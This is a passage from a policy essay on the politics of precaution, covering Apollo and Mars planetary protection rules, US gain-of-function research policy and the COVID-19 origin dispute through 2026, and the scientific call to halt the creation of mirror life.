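When Apollo 11 came down in the Pacific on 24 July 1969, the plan was to lift the capsule onto the recovery ship with a crane and move the astronauts directly into quarantine. But the sea was rough, and officials feared the capsule would swing into the side of the ship, so Navy divers opened the hatch in the water and handed isolation suits to the crew. This could have released any dangerous lunar organisms into the ocean before the astronauts' 21-day quarantine had properly started. It is hard to blame the officials, who had to weigh an obvious danger to three men against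 a hypothetical danger to everyone else. But their containment plan worked only in calm weather, and it was luck that the Moon turned out to be lifeless. NASA also quarantined the crews of Apollo 12 and 14, then ended the practice in 1971.

Later lapses concerned forward contamination. The Soviet Union said its early Mars probes met COSPAR's standards but released little evidence. The drill bits for NASA's Curiosity rover, launched in 2011, were supposed to stay in a sterile box until it reached Mars, but engineers opened the box before launch to fit one bit to the drill. Although they cleaned the bits again, opening the box broke the procedure that NASA's planetary protection officer had approved. NASA moved the mission to a less demanding category, which meant the rover could no longer land anywhere that seemed likely to support life.

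Outside supervision was weak as well. In 2000 NASA set up an advisory committee on planetary protection that included other federal agencies and foreign space agencies. A 2006 reorganisation placed it under a committee concerned with science missions, and some members worried about its independence. By 2016 it had stopped functioning, and NASA disbanded it the following year.

### Why the parties stayed out

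The National Academies list several reasons why states have not argued over Article IX. Few countries flew missions that raised contamination concerns, and the United States, which flew most of them, supported the rules. After Apollo the missions were robotic, no private company was involved, and the aim of avoiding biological contamination was narrow. These reasons concern relations between governments, but most also help explain why Democrats and Republicans had little to argue about.

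NASA both paid for the precautions and had to follow them. NIH imposed its recombinant DNA guidelines on universities, whereas NASA was largely regulating its own spacecraft. The precautions for the two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, cost about $400 million in 2018 dollars, roughly a tenth of the landers' budget. A company facing that bill would have had a strong reason to lobby Congress, but NASA included it in the cost of the mission, where taxpayers were unlikely to notice it.

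Planetary scientists also had a selfish reason to support the rules, since a contaminated Mars could ruin their own experiments. They had more to gain from waiting than molecular biologists did in the 1970s, who accepted delays mainly to protect other people. Many of those biologists soon decided that the delays were unnecessary. Planetary scientists' interests have diverged since the early 1990s, however, because the rules are strictest in the places most likely to contain life, and some researchers now see the rules as an obstacle to finding it.

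A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone cared. Congress paid little attention to planetary protection before 2015, and politicians gain nothing by taking sides on spore counts. This explanation is hard to separate from the others, because people had little reason to care about rules that placed no burden on them. Apollo 11 comes closest to testing it. The mission drew worldwide attention, and any danger would have been to everyone, yet the quarantine did not become a party issue. But the public was watching the astronauts rather than the containment rules, and interest faded quickly. Indifference is probably enough to explain why the parties stayed out. The institutions better explain why the disputes that did occur, such as those over Europa and Curiosity's drill, stayed inside NASA and its advisory committees.

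### Companies and crews

Several of those arrangements have been under strain for a decade. If they helped keep the dispute technical, it should become more political as they break down.

Critics complain that planetary protection rules cost too much, though the direct costs on recent missions are modest. *Ahead of Crewed Missions*, a Hebrew article by Blizovsky (2026), reports an April 2026 European Space Agency estimate that put them at up to about 5% of the cost of the Rosalind Franklin rover's landing mission and less than 1% for an orbiter. But one critic quoted by Lal and Trauberman compares the rules to a ball and chain, whose real burden is everything it stops the wearer from doing. A share of a mission's budget doesn't measure that burden, because it leaves out the missions that nobody proposed.

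Private companies create a different difficulty. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, had authority over launch and re-entry but not over what a company did in between, and in 2018 the National Academies found that no other federal regulator had that authority either. In 2018 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, announced that a new rocket would send a car to Mars. Nobody had sterilised the car for Mars, and the FAA had no procedure for deciding whether sending it would break the treaty. The agency approved the launch after establishing that the car would not reach Mars. In 2019 a private Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions. The US government learned about them only when the American non-profit responsible announced it afterwards.

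In April 2018 the House of Representatives passed a space commerce bill that would have directed the government not to presume that all its treaty obligations applied to private companies. It would also have created an advisory committee with at least three members from industry and no federal employees, whose duties would include reviewing how companies avoid contamination. The Senate had not acted on the bill when the National Academies finished their report. Agencies and scientists had handled planetary protection for sixty years, and it was now moving towards the legislature, as one would expect once companies stood to bear the cost, though it was still a minor part of the bill.

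Landing people on Mars would make the existing limits almost meaningless, because a human body carries trillions of microbes and cannot be sterilized. COSPAR acknowledges that a crew cannot do all its work inside closed systems, but maintains that the goals of planetary protection "should not be relaxed to accommodate a human mission to Mars". Its policy calls for robots to examine unfamiliar sites before people visit them, constant monitoring of the crew's microbes, and a way to quarantine the crew during and after the mission. The policy sets no numerical limit on how much contamination a crew may cause.

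NASA began to loosen its own approach after a review board led by the planetary scientist Alan Stern made 43 recommendations in 2019 (described in Defense Daily's *NASA's Planetary Protection Review Addresses Changing Reality of Space Exploration*). In July 2020, NASA issued two temporary directives, one on the Moon and one on crewed missions to Mars (NASA, 2020). SpaceNews reported that the Mars directive promised to balance exploration, science, commercial activities and safety. NASA had cancelled that directive by January 2026, according to *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026), a presentation to COSPAR. The presentation also called the programme to send people to the Moon and Mars "our #1 priority".

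### The return to probability in 2026

Jared Isaacman, who had commanded two private SpaceX flights, became NASA's administrator in December 2025. In a directive that Cowing (2026) published on 29 September in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*, Isaacman ordered NASA to start returning to a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission, in place of detailed rules about spores. Missions looking for life in their target regions would keep the existing requirements. The directive also includes an aim to "further reduce this threshold", which, taken literally, would make the limit stricter. NASA's planetary protection officer was to deliver recommendations by December 2026.

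On the same day, COSPAR's expert panel endorsed a similar change for Mars after a year of consultation (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*). Missions could either follow the existing rules or show by calculation that their chance of contaminating Mars over 50 years was no more than 1 in 10,000. The proposal still needed approval from COSPAR's governing bureau. NASA loosened its rules in 2020 and 2026, both times under President Trump, so a partisan split is conceivable. But Isaacman's main proposal is hard to portray as a Republican attack on science, because an international panel of scientists had reached a similar one through its own process.

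The change also revives the problem that led NASA to abandon the formula in the 1980s. NASA (2026) announced a team of outside experts, called M-FORCE, to reassess the chances that microbes escape from a spacecraft, survive and grow on Mars, which are the old formula's P<sub>R</sub>, P<sub>S</sub> and P<sub>g</sub>. The team has more than 60 years of data on the Martian surface and atmosphere, so it should be able to narrow the old range of estimates, but it still has no example of an Earth microbe growing on Mars. It met in Cleveland in the autumn. In *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*, published in late October, Cowing (2026) expected the team to report to Isaacman within weeks and to publish its findings once NASA had approved them.

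Limiting the risk of each mission does not limit the total risk. Ten missions that each run a risk of 1 in 10,000 have a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is still COSPAR's default limit for a whole planet. A hundred such missions would bring the risk to about 1 in 100. This mattered little when a few governments sent one spacecraft at a time, but it would matter a great deal if companies sent fleets.

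These changes concern microbes leaving Earth. The public has much more reason to worry about Martian samples coming back. COSPAR requires these samples to stay sealed until scientists have sterilised them or tested them for life and biological hazards. If the container may have leaked on the way home and sterilisation is impossible, the spacecraft must not return to the Earth or the Moon. Researchers are still working on the tests, and *Mars Sample Return Campaign* (Cowing, 2026) describes a protocol proposed in June. It is less clear who in the US government would decide that a return was safe. Under a 1977 presidential directive, the White House science office approves experiments that might have large-scale environmental effects, but in 2018 the National Academies called the directive out of date and unclear about other agencies' roles. The samples would also have to go to a containment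 laboratory, and residents of the town where it was located might react as Cambridge did in 1976.

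## Gain-of-function research before and after COVID-19

Questions about containment, and who should judge it, came up again in 2011, when two NIH-funded research groups reported that H5N1, a bird flu virus, could become able to spread through the air between mammals. People seldom caught H5N1 and hardly ever passed it on, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Supporters of such work wanted to know how a pandemic strain might arise in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape, or that the published results would help somebody make a weapon.

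Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, includes much routine biology. The policy dispute has always been about only the small part that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, but people have never agreed on which experiments belong in that part.

### An argument among experts

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, recommended that the two papers leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It reversed that advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. The researchers had meanwhile voluntarily stopped the experiments, as biologists did before Asilomar. Their moratorium lasted about a year, until January 2013, and a month later the government published new policies on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins, according to Yandell's *Regulating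 Dangerous Research*.

The White House announced the next moratorium, a pause in funding, in October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories that were unrelated to the bird flu papers. It covered research expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH responsible for this field, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions to identify the projects affected.

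Officials used the pause to work out how to weigh risks against benefits. NIH commissioned an independent study of both, and in 2016 the biosecurity board proposed extra oversight for a small class of experiments that might produce a highly transmissible and virulent human pathogen. The White House science office issued guidance in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. That December, under President Trump, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, turned the guidance into a review process, and funding could resume. HHS was the only department to set up such a process. NIH would decide whether a proposal was likely to involve an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, and if so, an HHS panel would assess the risks, the benefits and the researchers' ability to work safely.

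By then there were two loose camps of scientists. Supporters of the research argue that viruses mutate constantly, so studying likely changes in advance helps officials recognise a dangerous strain and decide which vaccines to stockpile. They say it might also lead to drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Opponents reply that the research does not lead to vaccines or treatments, and that safer methods, such as computer modelling, could teach scientists as much. Some add that exposing the public to the risks of this research is ethical only if no safer method would bring the same benefit.

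*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, looked for evidence on both sides of the debate. It found broad agreement that the research can be dangerous and that it has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. GAO had very little evidence to draw on, given that the debate has lasted more than a decade. Its search of journals from 2019 to 2024 found only 11 relevant items, including seven commentaries and two research articles. It also consulted seven policy reports and eight experts.

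The risks are no easier to measure, because nobody collects all the reports of laboratory accidents in one place. Suppose an escaped virus would kill ten million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year if the chance of an escape in a year of research is 1 in 10,000, but only one death a year if the chance is 1 in 10 million. These figures are invented, but the available records could not rule out either probability. Some researchers therefore doubt that a formal assessment can settle the matter. Others point out that risks are assessed with incomplete data in many fields.

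The split between the camps did not follow party. A Democratic administration imposed the 2014 pause and wrote the guidance for ending it, and a Republican administration put the guidance into practice. Britschgi (2025), who sympathises with the critics of the research, recalls in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that fear of a pandemic from a laboratory accident used to be mainstream. This evidence concerns governments and scientists, not voters, most of whom had probably never heard of the subject. Even in May 2026, 55% of likely voters polled said they were not very or not at all familiar with gain-of-function research (Rasmussen Reports, *Toplines*, 2026).

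### The origin of COVID-19

The first recorded cases of COVID-19 were in Wuhan, China, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses. Most scientists think the virus probably passed to people from animals. A World Health Organization group of 27 experts came to the same view in June 2025 after three years of work, as Michigan Public's *Anthony Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment in Rand Paul Senate hearing* (2026) reports. A 2024 analysis had also placed the virus and susceptible wildlife together in one part of a Wuhan market. A natural origin therefore looks more likely, but the question is not closed. China has not shared everything it knows, and the organisation's director-general says a laboratory leak must still be considered. American agencies disagree with one another. The FBI and the Department of Energy favour a laboratory origin, the latter with low confidence.

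Americans might have treated a leak as China's scandal if the US had not funded research in Wuhan. NIH had funded a project there, through the EcoHealth Alliance, to understand the risk of bat coronaviruses emerging in people. Nobody has shown that this project was connected to the pandemic. Critics nevertheless said the 2014 pause should have covered it and the HHS panel should have reviewed it later. NIH had concluded that it met the criteria for neither. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article from a campaign group, describes NIH scientists debating in 2016 whether the work needed stricter scrutiny and then letting it go ahead.

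At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, challenged NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, about research in Wuhan. Fauci replied that qualified staff had judged that the research was not gain-of-function. When Paul persisted, Fauci said that if anybody was lying, it was the senator (Fortune, 2021). Several experts told Roll Call (2021) that Fauci was right about the term, because the virus could already threaten people before anyone altered it. That was a poor answer to someone worried about the laboratory's safety. The definition has also changed repeatedly. Gounder (2026), in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, counts six rewritings in thirteen years.

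The parties in Congress then reached different conclusions about the virus's origin. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee reported that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research accident. The Democratic minority found in its own report that a laboratory origin and a natural origin were both plausible. In April 2025 the Trump administration launched a website that presented a laboratory origin as the truth, according to Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?*.

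By 2026 much of the argument was about Fauci personally. He had retired in December 2022, and President Biden had given him a pre-emptive pardon before leaving office. Paul, by then chairman of the Senate Homeland Security committee, published more than 1,000 pages of Fauci's diaries in July and accused him of a cover-up. Fauci wrote in the diaries that scientists had disagreed in February 2020 about the virus's origin. He later wrote that he was almost certain it had evolved naturally but was keeping an open mind. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist, called the early doubts "normal scientific questioning".

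Fauci appeared before the committee on 29 July and declined to answer questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Paul (2026), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul*, began with the million Americans who had died and called the funding of dangerous research in Wuhan perhaps one of the worst public health decisions in history. Other Republicans blamed Fauci for lockdowns and school closures and accused him of lying about vaccines (CIDRAP's *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment during congressional hearing*). Democrats said their colleagues were trying to entrap him. On 6 August the committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt (Associated Press' *Senate committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt for refusing to answer* (2026)). Roll Call's *Fauci could face criminal contempt charge following panel vote* (2026) reports that this could lead to a criminal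 charge. Because the vote was about Fauci's refusal to testify, it reveals little about what research rules either party wants.

### What the polls measured

Pew Research Center's *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab* (2020) reports a mid-March 2020 survey on the virus's origin, and Mediaite's *Poll Finds Republicans Twice as Likely as Democrats to Think Coronavirus Was* gives the results by party. Morning Consult asked a similar question in June 2021, as did Politico and Harvard, whose results appear in The Week's *Poll*. YouGov (2023) and a May 2025 YouGov poll asked whether the virus came from a laboratory in China.

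| Poll | Believe in a laboratory origin: Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, March 2020 (created in a laboratory) | 21% | 37% | 16 points |
| Morning Consult, early June 2021 | 32% | 70% | 38 points |
| Politico and Harvard, late June 2021 | 52% | 59% | 7 points |
| YouGov, March 2023 | 53% | 85% | 32 points |
| YouGov, May 2025 | 41% | 81% | 40 points |

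The two polls from June 2021 are hard to reconcile. Robert Blendon, who designed the Harvard poll, had expected a large partisan split but called belief in a lab origin bipartisan. In the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Democrats believe COVID-19 originated in Wuhan lab*, he pointed to Biden's decision to order an intelligence inquiry, which might have made the theory seem respectable to Democrats. But Biden ordered the inquiry in May, before either poll, so it doesn't readily explain why their results differ. The partisan gaps in the two polls also differ by 31 points, too much for sampling error to explain, so wording or method is the likelier reason. Either poll alone would have given a misleading picture of how partisan the question was.

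The YouGov polls are easier to compare because both asked about a laboratory in China. The gap between the parties widened between 2023 and 2025 mainly because the share of Democrats who believed in a laboratory origin fell by 12 points, while the Republican share fell by 4. Some Democrats may have dropped the theory because the Trump administration had adopted it, which would be an elite cue influencing the other party's supporters, but two polls cannot establish the reason. Distrust of officials was common in both parties, and in the 2025 poll 55% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no trust in what the government said about the origin.

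These poll questions are all about where the virus came from. Someone can believe it leaked from a laboratory and still want gain-of-function research to continue under better rules, or believe it came from an animal and want the research to stop. The polls therefore show a partisan dispute over the pandemic, but they are only weak evidence of one over gain-of-function research.

### From new rules to a ban

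The Biden administration's policy of May 2024 was partly a response to the Wuhan controversy, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). It combined the rules on enhanced pathogens with those on "dual-use" research, whose results could help someone make a weapon. More studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal.

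Both scientific camps largely welcomed the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus and complained mainly that the public would learn too little about the research under review (Zimmer and Mueller (2024)). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist in the camp that worried about impeding useful research, was largely optimistic but said much would depend on how officials interpreted it. The policy still left NIH and other funders to decide which of their own proposals needed the stricter review. Britschgi reports that under the 2017 framework the HHS panel had reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged.

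The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order called for ending federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and for suspending such research in the United States until the new policy was ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the order also called for a strategy on research done without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts called its wording vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

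In July 2025 NIH suspended funding for 40 projects under the order restricting gain-of-function research, and people on both sides of the debate objected to the list. Many of the projects involved bacteria or fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and one of the fiercest critics of gain-of-function research, accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying the order by failing to report their own projects. The September deadline passed without a policy, and the loudest complaints about the Republican administration's delay came from people who wanted the restrictions.

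The U.S. government finally published its policy on 28 July 2026, the day before Fauci's hearing. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sorts federally funded research as follows.

| Type of research | Status |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potentially dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if an independent body finds that it falls outside the prohibited category |
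| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by a listed institution or person | Prohibited |
| Other foreign research that could pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and the institution's safeguards |

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and changing which species it infects. Creating mirror organisms also counts. Research that could lead to one of these outcomes, but without a substantial risk of doing so, is classed as *potentially* dangerous. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves an institution or person on the foreign list.

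A proposal goes through several reviewers:

1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the work is, or could be, dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it could be, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps to assess the risks and benefits and to draw up a plan for reducing the risks.
3. The funding agency checks every declaration and passes potentially dangerous proposals that it is considering for funding to a single national review body.
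4. The body, whose members include officials and outside experts, should make its recommendation within 90 days.

The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. This partly addresses the old complaint that NIH reviewed its own grants. But the funding agencies set up the national body, and they still do the first sorting along with scientists and their institutions. A project that all of them misjudge will reach the national body only through an audit.

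In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, replied that the policy's categories were so broad that shutting down the research in them would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Gronvall, who had been hopeful about the 2024 policy, thought the new one was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease.

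Lipsitch's criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interest. He told reporters quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's text supports him. It states that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote instructs reviewers to weigh the value of any resulting medical products against the harm. That harm can include economic loss or the release of dangerous information, and the policy sets no threshold between a substantial risk and a merely possible one. Much will depend on the guidance that agencies must issue to institutions by mid-November 2026. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are both in place.

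### What changed after 2019

NIH was the main funder of gain-of-function research before and after the pandemic, and the two scientific camps kept making much the same arguments. Neither the funding source nor the scientific arguments alone can explain why the politics changed.

The pandemic is the obvious difference. Recombinant DNA research never harmed anyone, whereas Paul could begin with a million deaths and name the official whose institute had paid for research in Wuhan. The laboratory lapses of 2014 gave politicians a federal agency to blame, but nobody died, and the lapses led to a funding pause rather than a party quarrel. The link between the research in Wuhan and the pandemic deaths remained unproved, but a plausible suspicion was enough to make the dispute partisan.

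The timing complicates this explanation, because the parties were already 16 points apart in mid-March 2020, before most of the American deaths and more than a year before Paul and Fauci argued over definitions. Blendon observed that the laboratory theory had been a Trump talking point from the beginning and conservative media had carried it. These early messages may have started a division that the deaths then made far more bitter. COVID-19 also divided the parties over lockdowns, schools and vaccines, none of which depended on the origin of the virus. Republicans on Paul's committee raised all of these with Fauci, and a dispute about laboratory research would have been hard to keep separate from them.

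NIH both funded and reviewed research. In the 1970s this was an advantage, because the agency could write rules quickly and enforce them. After 2020 it became a liability, because NIH was under suspicion and had itself ruled that the Wuhan project needed no further review. HHS had made this worse by keeping its reviews largely private. In 2023 GAO asked HHS to tell the public more about who conducted the reviews and how, but by December 2025 it had not done so. Openness would hardly have prevented the dispute, but it would have given Fauci stronger evidence to cite than his own staff's judgment.

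Fauci had worked for presidents of both parties, but by 2026 Republicans were calling for his prosecution and Democrats were defending him. A person's opinion of the research could therefore easily follow from their opinion of him. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 50% of Americans were confident in the health information he had provided, down from 55% in April. In earlier surveys, which began in 2021 and asked only about COVID-19, the figure was between 63% and 71%. The published totals do not separate Democrats from Republicans, so they cannot show how much of the fall was partisan.

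Both parties evidently favor precaution on some issues. In many disputes over pollution or product safety, Democrats want more regulation and Republicans want less, but in the gain-of-function dispute a Republican administration banned a kind of research and Republican senators demanded stricter safeguards.

Despite the hearings, the parties have cooperated on the rules. The foreign list in the July 2026 policy relies on a section of a 2022 law that a Democratic Congress passed with Republican votes and Biden signed. The law was a huge spending bill, so the vote is weak evidence of agreement on biosecurity, but the section came from a package of pandemic measures led by Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican. Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board to review federal funding for high-risk research. The Homeland Security committee approved an earlier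 version in September 2024 under its Democratic chairman, Gary Peters. Although the two senators could work together on oversight, they disagreed over blame, and Peters later criticised Paul's hearing with Fauci for doing "real damage".

Paul reintroduced the bill in March 2025. Another Senate bill, from that February, would go further and deny federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous research would require a new law, because the government's control comes mainly from its funding. The Congressional Research Service's history includes an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Rules that rest on a president's authority are also easy to undo, as happened to the 2024 policy the day before it was due to take effect.

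## The call to stop mirror life

The July 2026 policy that banned dangerous gain-of-function research also bars federal money for creating mirror life, which does not yet exist. Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. With few exceptions, life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Mirror life would be a self-replicating organism built entirely from the opposite forms. According to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, Louis Pasteur raised the possibility in the nineteenth century, and scientists might be able to make such an organism in 10 to 30 years.

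Chemists can already make individual mirror molecules, and some hope to use them as drugs because they are stable in the body and tend not to provoke the immune system. This work is usually called mirror biology, and hardly anyone in the dispute wants to stop it.

### What scientists fear

The qualities that make mirror molecules promising as drugs could make a mirror bacterium dangerous. Immune defences rely on molecules that fit one another's shape. To raise a full response, the body has to cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, and its enzymes would probably be poor at cutting mirror proteins. James Smith, a scientist at the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that supports discussion of the subject, described this concern at a September 2025 workshop in Washington, whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Smith noted that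 people who lack one important immune pathway often die young, and mirror bacteria might evade several at once. Animals share much of their immune machinery, so many species could be at risk, and plants might be too.

Outside the body, mirror bacteria might escape most of what limits ordinary bacteria. Viruses that attack bacteria almost certainly couldn't infect them, and other predators might be less effective against them too. If mirror bacteria could also find enough food, they might persist in soil or water and repeatedly expose people and animals to infection. Researchers might develop treatments for people, but they could hardly treat every wild species.

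All of this is reasoning from how known organisms work. Nobody has observed a mirror organism doing anything.

### From research plans to a warning

In 1992, two scientists commenting on a mirror enzyme in *Science* urged their colleagues to think through the implications of mirror life before anybody made it. Few did so over the next three decades, and some researchers set out to build a mirror cell. One was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had a US National Science Foundation grant for work toward one. She stopped after looking into the risks and became the first author of the article that started the present dispute.

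That article, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with a much longer technical report. Its 38 authors came from ten countries. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, given what scientists now know, because the possible harm was unprecedented and the benefits looked small. They supported continued research on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells. They also wanted open research into the dangers that did not bring anyone closer to making mirror bacteria, and a discussion of whether to regulate the technologies that might lead to them.

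Paul Berg and his colleagues made a similar request in 1974, but biologists could already do the experiments that their letter asked them to put off. The call to stop mirror life came years or decades before anyone could create it, so scientists gave up very little by complying.

Several meetings followed in 2025, including a round table held by the UK Government Office for Science in January and conferences at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety acknowledged the possible risks, defended research on mirror molecules for medicine and supported further discussion. The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, went furthest, recommending a precautionary global moratorium in a draft report that July. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics at the University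 of Wisconsin, pointed out at the Washington workshop that nobody would have the means to enforce it.

### Who pays, and who would lose

The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund has backed much of this discussion. It supported the Paris and Manchester meetings, and the National Academies held their workshop at its request. Its advisory committee consists of eleven people who co-wrote the *Science* article. A sceptic could reasonably object that people who had already decided against mirror bacteria helped arrange the debate about them.

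The Washington workshop gives some reason to think this did not determine the outcome. The organisers spent much of the first day on the uses of mirror molecules, and several speakers doubted that anyone knew enough to assess the threat. The proceedings record what individuals said and do not endorse a ban. The British, German and UNESCO work did not involve the fund, and RAND paid for its own guide. Even so, most of these groups were responding to the same article and technical report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached its view independently.

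Hardly anyone would lose much from a ban on mirror organisms. No company sells them or depends on them. The main practical use for mirror bacteria in the technical report was making mirror molecules, many of which chemists already make in other ways. The researchers who had hoped to build a mirror cell had the most to give up, and one of them, Adamala, was among those calling for a halt.

Companies and laboratories developing mirror drugs could lose a good deal if officials made the restrictions too broad. The 2024 article explicitly excluded their work from the restrictions it proposed, and Smith said the Manchester meeting had clearly shown the importance of doing so. The exclusion made scientific sense, and it also gave the people most likely to organise against restrictions little reason to do so.

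### Too early, or too vague?

John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). The remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely the danger is, whether to restrict anything yet, and where a restriction should begin.

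Some researchers think the alarm is premature. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) told Congress that some researchers questioned calling for moratoriums so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or documented a threat from it. At the workshop, Karl Thompson, a member of the planning group's closing panel, said significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing. Another panellist, Romy Chakraborty, thought it was too soon to settle on measures to reduce the risk.

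The sceptics also have specific reasons to doubt the worst predictions. Some mirror-form amino acids and sugars occur in nature, so living things already encounter them. A group of scientists responded to the *Science* article by suggesting that immune systems might recognise the mirror sugars on a bacterium's surface. At least one study suggests that some antibodies prefer to bind right-handed amino acids, so the body might be able to make antibodies against mirror proteins, though nobody has tested this on a mirror cell. Nobody knows, either, whether such a cell could compete with natural bacteria that have had billions of years to adapt.

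Gene editing offers a reason to be cautious about early alarm. Charo recalled that the US government's annual worldwide threat assessment listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction in 2016. Later assessments described it only as a technology to watch, and eventually dropped it.

The reply to the sceptics depends on how much could be lost. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, suggested judging risky experiments by whether they would clearly benefit humanity, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether laboratories could do the work safely. Gerald Epstein, one of Glickstein's co-authors at RAND, objected that this was not enough "if the risk is credibly ending multicellular life on Earth". Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify such a risk. So someone who thinks mirror bacteria would very probably die out in the wild can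 still oppose making them, since there is so little to gain by finding out.

That is a good argument against creating the organism, but it does less to justify restrictions on earlier work. Mirror molecules have real medical uses, and the danger from any one of them is small. If each step towards a mirror cell looks harmless, researchers could reach the final one without an obvious place to stop. But if regulators stop them very early, they may block useful drugs to prevent an organism that would never have worked. Smith wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would pause and review the evidence. Other participants thought natural barriers might make it harder than it looked to get from early work to a mirror cell, and they disagreed about where to draw a line.

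Charo gave examples of badly drawn lines. Several bans on human cloning in the 1990s also covered laboratory research unrelated to producing a cloned child. Restrictions on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often covered embryos too, because legislators had defined a fetus as anything that developed from a fertilised egg. Charo also criticised moratoriums with no test for when they should end. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing advised a halt to some uses until there was a "societal consensus", without defining the term, and Charo considered this a disguised prohibition.

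The call to stop mirror life is open to the same criticism, because it is based on current knowledge and scientists have not agreed on what new knowledge would change the conclusion. They can test mirror molecules in animals or lab-grown tissue, as workshop participants suggested, but those tests cannot show how a whole organism would behave in a forest or an ocean. In the 1970s, NIH could feed altered bacteria to mice and check for infection, but the equivalent experiment here would require making a mirror organism, which the critics want to prevent.

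### Six words in a footnote

The U.S. government addressed mirror life in one short footnote, which appears twice in the July 2026 policy. The policy lists seven outcomes that can make research "dangerous." The first is enhancing the harmful consequences of a biological agent, and the footnote adds, "This includes creation of mirror organisms." The policy does not define a mirror organism or mention mirror molecules.

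The placement is awkward because someone building a mirror bacterium would be creating a new organism, not making an existing agent more harmful. The ban also applies only to research that could have significant negative consequences for society, so a researcher convinced that a particular mirror organism was harmless could argue that the ban did not apply. Officials evidently meant the footnote to rule out such projects, but a one-sentence definition would have made this much clearer.

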